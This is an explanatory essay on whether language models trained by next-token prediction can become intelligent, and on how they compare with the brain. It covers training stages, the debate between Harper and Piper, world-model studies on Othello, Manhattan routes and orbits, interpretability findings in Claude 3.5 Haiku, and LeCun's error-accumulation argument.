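# Whether intelligence or agency can arise from scaling next-token predictors, and how current models compare with the human brain

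## What the phrase "next-token predictor" refers to

A large language model is a computer program, used in chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that takes in text and produces more text. In the first and most expensive stage of building one, developers train it to predict how existing texts continue, one small unit (a token) at a time. Some people conclude from this that language models can only imitate, and that no increase in size or computing power will give them intelligence or goals. Others think that predicting text well enough requires real abilities. A separate argument is that the human brain has so many more connections than any model that machines with human-level ability, and the dangers they would bring, must be a long way off.

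Researchers used prediction to measure language before they used it to build machines. *They Are Brilliant Plagiarists, Tireless Bullshitters, and Persuasive Imposters*, a review of two books on AI, traces today's systems to a 1950 experiment by Claude Shannon, the creator of information theory. Shannon had people guess an unseen text letter by letter and used their correct guesses to calculate how predictable English is. He expressed the result in bits, which are also used to score language models.

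### Tokens, parameters and the loss

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Of the six models described in *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), the largest has a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens and the smallest has 64,256, so the smallest splits the same text into more tokens. Tokens can also represent images and sound. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) converted both into codes, added 131,072 image codes and 4,096 audio codes to the vocabulary of an existing text model, and continued training it to predict the next token, whether text, image or audio. The finished model still answers only in text.

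A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The K2 flagship has about 379 billion of them, which take up 758 gigabytes of storage. Only about 24 billion, called the active parameters, are used to process any one token. This is because most layers contain 192 alternative blocks, and the model selects eight of them for each token, in addition to one separate block that always runs.

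Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers (6,144 in the K2 flagship) and passes these lists through a stack of layers (61 in the same model). Each layer first applies attention, which adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and then transforms each list separately. The model uses the last token's final list to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

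In pretraining, the first stage, developers compare these probabilities with what an existing text actually contains. BorisTheBrave, in *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term*, uses the sentence "The cat sat on the mat", which yields one exercise per word: after "The" comes "cat", after "The cat" comes "sat", and so on. The model's penalty on each exercise, called the loss, is

loss = −log₂ p(actual next token | all the tokens before it).

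Suppose the model gives "sat" a probability of 0.25. The logarithm of 0.25 to base 2 is −2, so the loss is 2 bits. A probability of 0.5 would give a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 0.01 about 6.6 bits. A model that gave every token in the K2 vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of about 17.9 bits every time. (Engineers mostly use natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.) After each batch of exercises, an algorithm called gradient descent moves each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. A full training run includes trillions of these exercises.

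The probability a model assigns to a text is the product of the probabilities it gives each token in turn, so the losses on the tokens add. If the model gave "sat" a probability of 0.25 and the following "on" a probability of 0.5, it gave the pair a probability of 0.125, and its total loss is 2 + 1 = 3 bits. The total loss over a document is therefore minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the whole document, which makes the task broader than the word "next" suggests.

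### From pretraining to a working assistant

A "true" next token exists whenever a model is trained to match a finished text. The K2 flagship's training included stages that met this condition and one that did not. The figures come from *K2-Horizon*.

| Stage | What training makes more likely | Amount | True next token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The next token of an existing text | 15.1 trillion tokens | Yes |
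| Mid-training | The same, on more carefully chosen texts | About 1.9 trillion tokens | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Whatever the model did in attempts that scored well | 4.7 days | No |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The next token of a demonstration | 330 billion tokens, 8.6 days | Yes |
| Use | Nothing, since the parameters stay fixed | – | No |

The pretraining data included web pages, computer code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. Across the K2 project, software pipelines generated about ten trillion tokens of synthetic pretraining text, so the "true" next token often came from another program rather than a human writer. Mid-training kept the same objective but used a larger share of long documents, reasoning and records of AI agents at work.

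A base model has had only pretraining, and all later training is called post-training. For the K2 flagship, post-training began with reinforcement learning. The team trained a separate copy of the model for each of five fields, including search, tool use and scientific reasoning. Each copy acted in an environment, such as an isolated computer or a conversation with a simulated user, and a program scored the outcome. Training then made the behaviour in successful attempts more likely. Nobody had written down the correct output for each step, so there was no true next token for the model to match, and two quite different attempts could earn the same score.

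Developers also use methods that fall between these. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines supervised fine-tuning as training on pairs of prompts and responses with the ordinary next-token loss, so the true token is the one in the sample response. In direct preference optimisation, the model trains on two existing responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, and learns from the comparison between them.

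Reinforcement learning with automatic scoring became a major part of training fairly recently. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher whom Willison (2025) quotes, described it as the stage that developers added in 2025, and observed that models trained this way learn to break problems into intermediate steps. Developers can also return to next-token training after this stage. The K2 Team, for example, merged its five copies into one model and finished with supervised fine-tuning, which is next-token training.

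When people use the finished model, software picks a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Many products put the model inside a scaffold, which is software that runs the model in a loop, carries out the commands it writes (such as opening a file or running a program) and adds the results to the text. The continuation does not exist until the model produces it, so there is no correct next token to check its predictions against, although people can still check whether a program ran or an answer was right.

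### Three meanings of one phrase

"Next-token predictor" may describe a model's output interface, which takes in text and returns probabilities for the next token. Base models and finished assistants both have this interface, except for the less common diffusion models, which do not write strictly in sequence. One can infer almost nothing about ability from this description, because a table of how often each word follows every other word has the same interface, and so would a grandmaster who had to give odds on the next move in a chess record.

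The phrase may instead name the pretraining objective, the loss set out above. Two models can share an interface and differ a good deal because their training had different objectives. In a 2022 comparison that appears in UT Austin's *How models are made*, a set of lecture slides, human raters preferred the answers of InstructGPT, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. GPT-3 had only next-token pretraining, and InstructGPT had also had fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. (The raters were judging helpfulness on one set of prompts. The result does not make the small model the more capable one.)

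The phrase can also be a claim about internal computation, meaning what the model's layers do between input and output. Used this way, it usually suggests that the model only consults statistics about which words tend to follow which. We can't tell whether that is true from the interface or the training objective. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, likewise distinguishes the process that shaped a system from how the system ended up working.

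Writers easily confuse these meanings. Today in Tabs' *A.I. Isn't People* rejects the idea that nobody really understands language models, pointing out that Karpathy has written a working one in 200 lines of code. Those lines specify the interface, the objective and the procedure for adjusting parameters, but not what the billions of parameters in a large trained model compute. A person could read all 758 gigabytes of the K2 flagship without finding that out. David Bau, who studies the insides of neural networks, makes this distinction correctly in Mounk, *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*. He can describe in a few sentences how developers train a model, but he calls how it works inside a mystery.

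A statement can be true in one of these senses and false in another. "The model produces one token at a time" is true of the interface. "The model computes nothing beyond the next token" sounds equivalent, but it is a claim about the computation, and there is evidence against it. BorisTheBrave points to work by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which found that a model writing verse had represented the coming rhyme before it reached the end of the line. Similarly, "the model was trained to match existing text" is true of pretraining but false of reinforcement learning.

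### The argument from prediction

The case against intelligence in language models goes as follows when one writes out its steps.

1. Current AI systems are next-token predictors.
2. Next-token predictors cannot have intelligence or agency.
3. So current systems, however far developers scale them up, will not have intelligence or agency, and will not pose the dangers that depend on them.

The last clause has limits even if everything before it is true, because a tool without goals can still do great harm when someone with goals uses it.

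The two premises support the conclusion only if the phrase means the same thing in both. If the phrase refers to the interface, premise 1 is plainly true, but premise 2 then needs a reason why writing one token at a time should rule out intelligence, since people also write one word after another. If it refers to the training objective, premise 1 is false of today's assistants. Changing it to "systems that got most of their training from next-token prediction" would fix this, but premise 2 would then have to be a claim about what such training can never teach. Premise 2 is most plausible if the phrase refers to the computation inside the model, since a system that only looked up word frequencies could do little with a new problem. But premise 1 is then an empirical claim that has to be tested by examining how the models work internally.

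Tyler Austin Harper argued in The Atlantic in June 2025 that language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all", and that they write "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about which word comes next. Kelsey Piper replied in 2026 in The Argument with *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*. She called the claim that AI systems merely predict the next word "highbrow misinformation", meaning that writers phrase it so that it is rarely literally false but always misleading.

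Piper installed the base version of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and asked it who was president in 1880. The model continued the text instead of answering, inventing details about a president who had resigned under fire. When she added an instruction to answer in iambic pentameter, it continued that text too, with a passage about the letters of a Mrs. Taylor. Current assistants answer such questions and at least attempt the metre. Piper concluded that they are no longer simply next-token predictors, and that almost all of their intelligent behaviour comes from training after pretraining.

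Piper's first conclusion is right if the phrase refers to the objective, but her second goes too far. GPT-2 is a very weak model, as she acknowledges, so her test can't separate the effect of missing post-training from the effect of small size. Base models also no longer learn only from raw web pages, where a question is seldom followed by its answer. *K2-Horizon* lists question-answering text and examples of instructions being carried out among its pretraining data. The K2 Team credits pretraining with most of the model's knowledge and its general language ability, and describes post-training as sharpening the model in selected domains.

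Piper also pointed out that an assistant will write improbable text on request, which she thought odd for a machine that can only produce the most likely word. This is her weakest point, because surprising text is likely to follow a request for it, and a good enough pure predictor would therefore produce it.

A reader objected beneath the column that all language models are next-token predictors at every stage, that fine-tuning only shifts the probabilities, and that nearly all the information is in the base model. The first claim is correct as a description of the interface, and the last is close to the K2 Team's own account. But shifting the probabilities can change a great deal, because they determine everything a model writes. A large enough shift turns a system that continues questions into one that answers them. Tsilivis et al. (2026) proved in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token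 Prediction Facilitates Learning* that, in a simplified setting, models trained by prediction and then by reinforcement can efficiently learn to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, provided that worked-out examples are not vanishingly rare in the data.

Harper's contrast between thinking and guessing concerns the computation inside the model, so none of this addresses it. Piper's other argument comes closer, because it starts from behaviour. While she was writing, Claude Code, a scaffold for programming, was modifying a video game for her. She told it that the game had crashed and that a picture of the error message was on her desktop. It found the picture, read the message and fixed the fault, after which the game ran. If finding and fixing one's own mistakes takes some intelligence, then premise 2 is false if Claude is a next-token predictor, and premise 1 is false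 if it is not. A defender can reply that intelligence in the relevant sense requires consciousness or a body, but then, as Piper says, the argument no longer depends on token prediction. Her evidence is one person's experience, and the reader who objected had a worse one, with bugs that took so long to find that the help was "at best break-even".

Two related positions are more careful. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, hold that people should see large models less as intelligent agents than as a technology for drawing on what other humans have recorded, like writing, print or internet search. A reader of BorisTheBrave suggested that people who use the phrase "next-token predictor" know that reinforcement learning exists, and mean that many of the models' weaknesses, such as skills that vary with the available training data, come from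 the large part that next-token prediction plays in making them. That is a reasonable hypothesis about where models will do badly, but it is a much weaker claim than the "cannot" in premise 2.

### The argument from the brain

The other argument compares quantities, using the following terms. A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends out its own, mostly as spikes, which are brief electrical pulses that travel along its fibre. A synapse is a connection through which one neuron influences another. Its strength can change with experience, which is why people often compare synapses to a model's parameters. For computers, the usual measure is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. Developers measure the total computation used to train a model in FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP/s.

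The argument then runs:

1. The human brain is vastly more complex than any existing model.
2. Human-level ability needs complexity comparable to the brain's.
3. So AI with human-level ability, and the danger that would come with it, is far off.

The comparison with the brain is hard to reconcile with the argument from prediction, although people often make both. The comparison is only worth making if size matters, and size doesn't matter if next-token predictors can never be intelligent.

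"Complexity" has no unit, so checking premise 1 requires choosing a measure. We could compare parameters with synapses, the speed of computers with an estimate of the brain's, or a model's training text with a growing child's experience. These comparisons may not all favour the brain, and those that do may differ in how much they favour it. Premise 2 has to use the same measure as premise 1. The brain's existence proves that a system of its complexity is enough for human-level ability, but a simpler system might also be enough, so the brain gives premise 2 less support than it may seem to.

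The conclusion "far off" also depends on how fast models grow. A model a thousand times too small is about ten doublings short, which would take a century if models doubled in size every ten years, but a decade if they doubled every year.

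## What a model has to learn in order to predict text well

Premise 2 of the argument from prediction depends on a limit to what next-token training can teach, usually that a model can learn only which words tend to follow which. Defenders of language models reply that this describes only weak predictors. Texts record events that had causes, and past a certain point a predictor can improve only by taking those causes into account. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives the example of a detective novel in which the detective names the murderer after hundreds of pages of characters and clues. He argues that a model must have understood a good deal of the book to predict the name well.

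Suppose the detective novel in Sutskever's example has eight suspects, and the model has to predict the culprit's name. A model that has only kept track of the suspects' names gives each a probability of 1/8, for a loss of 3 bits. A model that has also learned the conventions of the genre, such as that the culprit is rarely the obvious suspect, might narrow the list to two, for a loss of 1 bit. Only removing that last bit requires working through the clues. The example therefore supports Sutskever, but it also shows that a model can remove most of the loss without the reasoning he describes. Since the name is one word in a book of perhaps a hundred thousand, it isn't clear that training will ever remove the rest.

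### How hard the task can get

The average loss of a model has two parts:

average loss = H + D.

A model's loss is the sum of H and D. H is the entropy of the text, which is the unpredictability that even a perfect predictor would face. D is the extra loss from errors in the model's probabilities, and it is never negative. If a story reports the roll of a fair die, H is about 2.6 bits for that word, and a more intelligent model could not reduce it. Training can reduce only D, so the most a model can learn from predicting text depends on what it would take to bring D to zero.

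Predicting some text well would take more ability than its writer had, as the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). The internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. Whoever wrote the line "3599, 59, 61" only had to multiply, but a model reading from left to right sees 3599 first and has to factor it. The answer is fully determined, so the entropy H is zero and the whole loss is D, the model's own error. Yet nobody knows a practical way to factor the product of two primes hundreds of digits long on an ordinary computer.

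Yudkowsky also gives more ordinary examples. The results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment found, and a news story reports the day's events, which perhaps nobody could have foreseen. People make mistakes when they write, and predicting which mistake a particular person will make is harder than making it. He compares the predictor to an actress playing an error-prone character. She has to work out which errors the character would make, but getting them right doesn't make her error-prone herself. He also quotes Sutskever's short statement of the thesis, that learning to predict text means learning to predict the processes of which the text is a shadow.

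In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky called it "naked mathematical truth" that the models' training task is harder than being a human. A reader objected that the comparison makes no sense without specifying how well each task must be done, since perfectly predicting the signals from one's own retina would also require understanding more or less everything. Yudkowsky agreed that the comparison would be false if taken that way, but said he had been answering a narrower claim, that a system trained on human text has no reason to learn anything humans can't do. The post refutes that claim, because the loss still rewards improvement past the human level.

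Another reader saw no reason to think that a network of realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of data, would ever predict that well. This is a fair objection to inferring a model's actual abilities from its training objective. Failing on every list of large primes barely raises a model's average loss, because such lists are a tiny share of all text. The model also has only a fixed number of layers in which to compute each prediction.

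### Prediction as compression

A good predictor of text is also a good compressor. Suppose a sender and a receiver have copies of the same model. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible next tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. She keeps the piece for the actual token, divides it in the same way for the following token, and continues to the end of the text. If the model gives "sat" a probability of 0.25 and then "on" a probability of 0.5, the remaining piece is 0.125 wide. She then sends a binary fraction that falls inside the final piece, which takes about −log₂ w bits for a piece of width w, or about 3 bits in this example. The receiver runs the model, checks which piece contains the fraction at each step, and recovers the tokens one at a time.

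Arithmetic coding uses a model's predictions to compress text. For any text, the compressed file's length is within about two bits of the model's total loss on that text, so a model with a lower loss produces a smaller file.

The connection matters because rules compress better than lists of instances. A program that can multiply can reproduce a table of a million products from the factors alone. The K2 flagship, whose training the previous section described, was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, which would take up about 34 terabytes at 17.9 bits each. Its parameters take up 0.758 terabytes, about 45 times less. A zip program could shrink the text several times over, but nowhere near 45 times. Unless the text was extraordinarily repetitive, the model can't contain a copy of it and must have kept some more economical description.

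We can't tell from this what kind of description it is. A zip program also exploits regularities, mostly repeated strings, but nobody thinks it knows anything about the world.

### Whether the objective describes the thinking

In Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, Scott Alexander used an analogy with people to argue for distinguishing the process that shaped a system from how the system works. Evolution selected human genomes for survival and reproduction. A genome is too small to hold a native language or a mother's face, so it builds a brain that learns. According to one influential theory, the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input. Someone doing a sum is the product of both processes, but they are thinking about carrying the one, not about sex or their next sensation. Alexander compares AI companies to evolution and next-token prediction to learning from the senses.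 A model doing a sum could likewise be doing ordinary arithmetic.

Alexander concedes that the popular analogy between reproduction and next-token prediction mixes up two levels, because reproduction should be compared to AI companies' pursuit of profit. The corrected analogy depends on the predictive theory of the brain, which not every reader will accept.

Natural selection acts on genomes and affects thoughts only through a lifetime of development, whereas gradient descent directly adjusts the parameters a model computes with, so the resulting mechanism has less room to drift from the objective. A base model also outputs a prediction at every step, as it was trained to do, whereas a person doing arithmetic is not reproducing.

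The analogy's larger weakness is that it shows only that deep processing is possible. Selection for reproduction produced mathematicians, but it also produced frogs that snap at any small dark thing that moves. Alexander is right that the training objective doesn't imply shallow processing, but it doesn't imply deep processing either.

### Form without meaning

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known opposing argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. They define form as the observable marks or sounds of a language, and meaning as the relation between those forms and what speakers intend to convey, which usually concerns things outside language.

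"Climbing towards NLU" contains a thought experiment about two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how each person will reply. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It handles small talk well. Then the other person writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with only some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, and nothing in the old messages helps it answer.

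Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors followed in 2021 with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which is mostly about the costs and harms of large models. It introduced the now common term "stochastic parrot" for a system that strings together pieces of language according to how they usually combine, without reference to meaning, which readers supply themselves.

Part of the octopus argument is that the octopus's use of "coconut" has no connection with actual coconuts, however well it predicts. That may be true, and better prediction wouldn't refute it, because the claim doesn't depend on how well the octopus performs. For the same reason, the claim doesn't imply that the octopus will fail at any task, so it can't set a limit on how capable or dangerous a language model could be.

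The story also implies that the octopus will be exposed as soon as something new happens, which can be tested. This seems obvious in the story because the octopus has heard only two people chatting. A language model trains on trillions of tokens, including advice about bears and manuals on tying things to sticks. Enough text about sticks contains a lot of information about how they relate to hands, string and animals, even though the model never encounters a real one. Researchers can measure how much of a world's structure a network can recover from form alone by choosing a world small enough that they know the right answer.

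Researchers also have to rule out shortcuts. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that in a world with finitely many states and fixed rules, a model has recovered the rules if its predictions about which tokens can come next are always exactly right. But being almost always right guarantees very little. The paper gives the example of a version of Connect-4 with 7 columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A model that ignores the board and always gives each column a probability of 1/7 still proposes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

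### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to continue game records written as lists of squares. They didn't give it the rules or show it the board. Each of the 60 playable squares was represented by a symbol unrelated to the others, so the network was in much the same position as the octopus.

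After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began at C5, one of the four possible openings. On the excluded games, its top choice was illegal 0.02% of the time.

They then looked for the board inside the network with a probe, a small separate classifier that tried to tell from the network's internal numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares, or roughly one square per board. The same kind of probe on an untrained network was wrong about 26.2%, which shows that the probe wasn't working out the board by itself.

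A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues tested whether changing that information changed the predictions. They altered the network's internal numbers until the probe read one disc as having the other colour, then checked whether the predicted moves suited the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the predicted set of legal moves had an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. Across another 1,000 positions that legal play can never produce, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. Statistics about which moves follow which can't easily explain the second result, because no game in the training data reached those positions.

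Later work strengthened the finding. Linear probes had failed in the original study, with errors above 20%, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a linear representation in the same network. Probe results depend on whether discs are labelled by whose turn it is or as black and white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all had learned the board's layout.

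A network trained to predict Othello moves may represent only part of the board. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) further trained such models to write out the whole board. The models' boards often contained mistakes, but the incorrect boards frequently had the same legal moves as the real ones. The models seem to have recovered just enough of the board to predict the next move.

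Training data also makes a large difference. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues tested whether Li's networks had a coherent model of the board. The one trained on random games passed. Another, trained on about 112,000 championship games, a smaller and less varied set, usually failed to recognise when two openings led to the same position.

### Taxi routes

The main experiment in that 2024 study used a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Vafa and colleagues generated routes between pairs of intersections and wrote each one as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the next turn. Some trained on shortest routes, some on shortest routes with random disturbances to simulate traffic, and some on random walks.

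All the networks did very well on the usual measures. Almost every turn they predicted was legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path 97% of the time. The new tests were stricter. The compression test checks whether a network allows exactly the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination ahead. The distinction test checks whether it can tell apart routes that reach different places. A perfect map scores 1 on both tests.

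| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with 50% random detours | Valid routes with 75% adversarial detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | ~100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, disturbed | ~100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | ~100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 97% | 51% |

In the detour tests, software replaced some of the network's turns with other legal ones. In the adversarial version, it chose the turn that the network ranked lowest. Replacing 1% of turns at random cut the shortest-route network's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%. Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, which had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. A true map with random errors added at the same rate was far cleaner, so occasional errors didn't seem to explain these flaws.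 They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of the random-walk network and came to a different conclusion. They could read the current intersection from the network's internal numbers with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. The representation of an intersection also encoded the exact set of legal turns there in 99.4% of cases. They then changed the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network responded in at least one trial by making the turn that would reach the destination from the new position. A separate part of the network encoded the direction of the destination. When they removed that part, the network still made legal turns but could seldom reach distant destinations.

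Beckmann and colleagues found that the network's internal map is good, but that it produces bad routes when it loses track of its position. It packs thousands of intersections into a small part of its internal space, so their representations overlap. Late in a long ride, with the destination still far off, the signal for the current position weakens. The signal for a different intersection can then dominate, and the network predicts turns that are legal there instead. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test that produced the tangled map. Removing the interference cut the probability of illegal turns by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure. Even where the network had failed the compression test, it represented both routes as ending at the same, correct intersection.

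I find this persuasive for the random-walk network, but not for the other two, which the detailed analysis did not cover and whose performance collapsed after a few detours. The random-walk network is also still fragile, since a driver with a perfect map gets lost if he loses track of where he is. But we can't infer a bad map from bad routes alone. Some of the weakness may also come from particular network designs. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reported that making the network deeper greatly improved results on this benchmark, while making it wider barely helped.

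### Planetary orbits

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network trained to predict orbits had learned the law of gravity. They simulated planets moving around suns, divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins to turn positions into tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true values (an R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further on a small number of examples to output the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its outputs.

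Newton's law of gravity makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The procedure produced nonsensical formulas instead. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass, and each sample of solar systems gave a different formula. The same procedure recovered the correct law when applied to a system that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

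Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the tokens. Each bin starts training with its own random list of numbers, so at first nothing marks neighbouring bins as close together. In Vafa's trained network, the best linear reading of a planet's position reached an R² of only 0.86, which is a poor basis for computing distances. In a simpler experiment with waves, Liu and colleagues measured how this error depends on the number of training tokens, N, and the number of bins, V:

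1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / N^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins makes the error about 2.5 times as large, and it takes about 2.2 times as much data to make up for it.

They then gave transformers the coordinates as plain numbers, adding some noise in training to keep errors from building up. A network given the last 100 positions in effect learned Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses. It represented the ellipse's dimensions almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). A network given only two positions represented the force better than the ellipse's dimensions, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force, so it had in effect learned Newton's description of orbits in terms of forces.

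The ellipse network predicted better over long stretches, which is a problem for the strong form of Sutskever's argument. Vafa's simulation left out the pull of planets on each other, and Liu's had only one planet per sun, so every planet in both followed an ellipse. Nothing in the data required the force law, so training didn't favor it. Different processes can produce the same data, and learning to predict that data doesn't distinguish between them. Text from the whole internet is far more varied than a set of elliptical orbits, which should rule out many more shortcuts, but nobody has shown that it rules out all of them.

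### Inside a working language model

The evidence is patchier for natural language, because nobody can write down the correct internal model to compare against. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often accepted a further statement after one set and rejected it after the other. Its compression score, which measures this kind of consistency, was 0.21. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the researchers examined only its answers.

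In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a more readable stand-in for the network out of 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. They traced which features influenced which others, then tested their hypotheses by suppressing or activating features in the original model.

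Lindsey and colleagues asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that the model used a direct association between Dallas and Austin alongside a second path that first identified the state as Texas. When they replaced the model's Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". The second path is a small piece of reasoning that is hard to describe as looking up which word usually follows.

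The work on rhyme mentioned in the previous section used the same method. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing them and activating a feature for "green" changed the probable final word, but only when done at the line break. Learning to predict text could plausibly teach such planning. Human poets choose their words with the rhyme in mind, so a model that has guessed the rhyme can better predict the words leading up to it. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, though, because the model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had also been through post-training.

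Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they found planned words in about half of the poems. The published cases are the successes, so they show that these mechanisms exist in one model, but not how common they are. Anthropic's summary of the research adds that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in this model as in a smaller one. This suggests that the models have concepts that aren't tied to any one language, and that the larger model has more of them.

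*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. If lines hold 80 characters, the current line has 74, and the next word has nine letters, the next token should be a line break. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it must have learned how long each token is and must keep a running total.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents the character count as a position along a curve in a space of few dimensions, and that attention twists these curves to make the prediction. Alexander's rough explanation is that the curve is a compromise. A separate dimension for every possible count would require about a hundred dimensions, and a single straight line would be too coarse to read accurately, but a curve needs only about six dimensions. Counting characters is much simpler than solving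 a murder, and it requires no knowledge of the world beyond the page. But a table of which tokens usually follow which could not do it, because the right answer depends on a sum that does not appear in the text.

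## Arguments that generating one token at a time limits what a model can do

Several critics think that having to write answers one token at a time limits what a model can do, however much it has learned from prediction. If they are right, premise 2 of the argument from prediction holds even when "next-token predictor" refers only to the output interface.

### Error accumulation

Yann LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, gave the best-known argument in one line of algebra. LeCun is a pioneer of neural networks and was then Meta's chief AI scientist. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

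P(correct) = (1 − e)^n.

If e, the chance of an error at each token, is 0.001, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer 0.005% of the time. LeCun concluded that such models "are doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix them. According to the trade publication PPC Land, he repeated the claim at a New York University seminar in September 2025, where he recommended an architecture that predicts abstract representations instead of tokens.

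The formula gives every token the same chance of ruining the answer, but a wrong turn is much likelier at the choice of method in a proof than in the middle of a stock phrase. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) therefore separates k key tokens, with error rate e_key, from the rest, with a much lower rate e_non:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k).

Suppose that 100 of an answer's 10,000 tokens are key, that each key token has a 0.001 probability of being wrong, and that the other tokens are always right. The answer is then correct 90% of the time. But if key tokens always make up 1% of the text, a million-token answer contains 10,000 of them, and its chance of being correct falls back to 0.005%. So this revision only delays the collapse in accuracy, unless the share of key tokens shrinks as texts get longer.

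Errors can also depend on each other in ways that reduce accuracy. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on repetitive tasks and found that accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a certain length, then dropped to zero faster than exponentially. Independent errors at a constant rate can't produce such a sharp drop. According to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025), LeCun acknowledged that independence is a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked whether models might correct themselves.

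Whether a model can recover from a wrong token depends on whether its whole text has to be correct or only its final answer. LeCun's slide draws the correct answers as branches in a tree of all possible texts, and a text that has left those branches can't return to them. That is true if every word has to be right. But a model that works through a problem before answering may write that 17 × 24 is 398, check the multiplication and replace it with 408, so that its final answer is correct despite the mistake in its working. For such a model, e, the error rate per token in LeCun's argument, should include only the mistakes it never repairs, and we can't infer that rate from how often it picks a wrong token.

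*Faith and Fate* (2023), which LeCun's slide cites, contains a version of the argument that allows for recovery. If each step introduces an error with probability e, and a text that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability at most c, the chance of being right tends to at most

c / (c + e).

If the model never recovers from an error, c is 0 and the limit is zero, as LeCun says. If e is 0.001 and c is 0.01, the limit is about 91%. In this proof, recovery happens only by accident, when a faulty step turns a wrong input into the right result. A model that checks its work, or a scaffold that runs the model's code and feeds back the error message, could raise c substantially.

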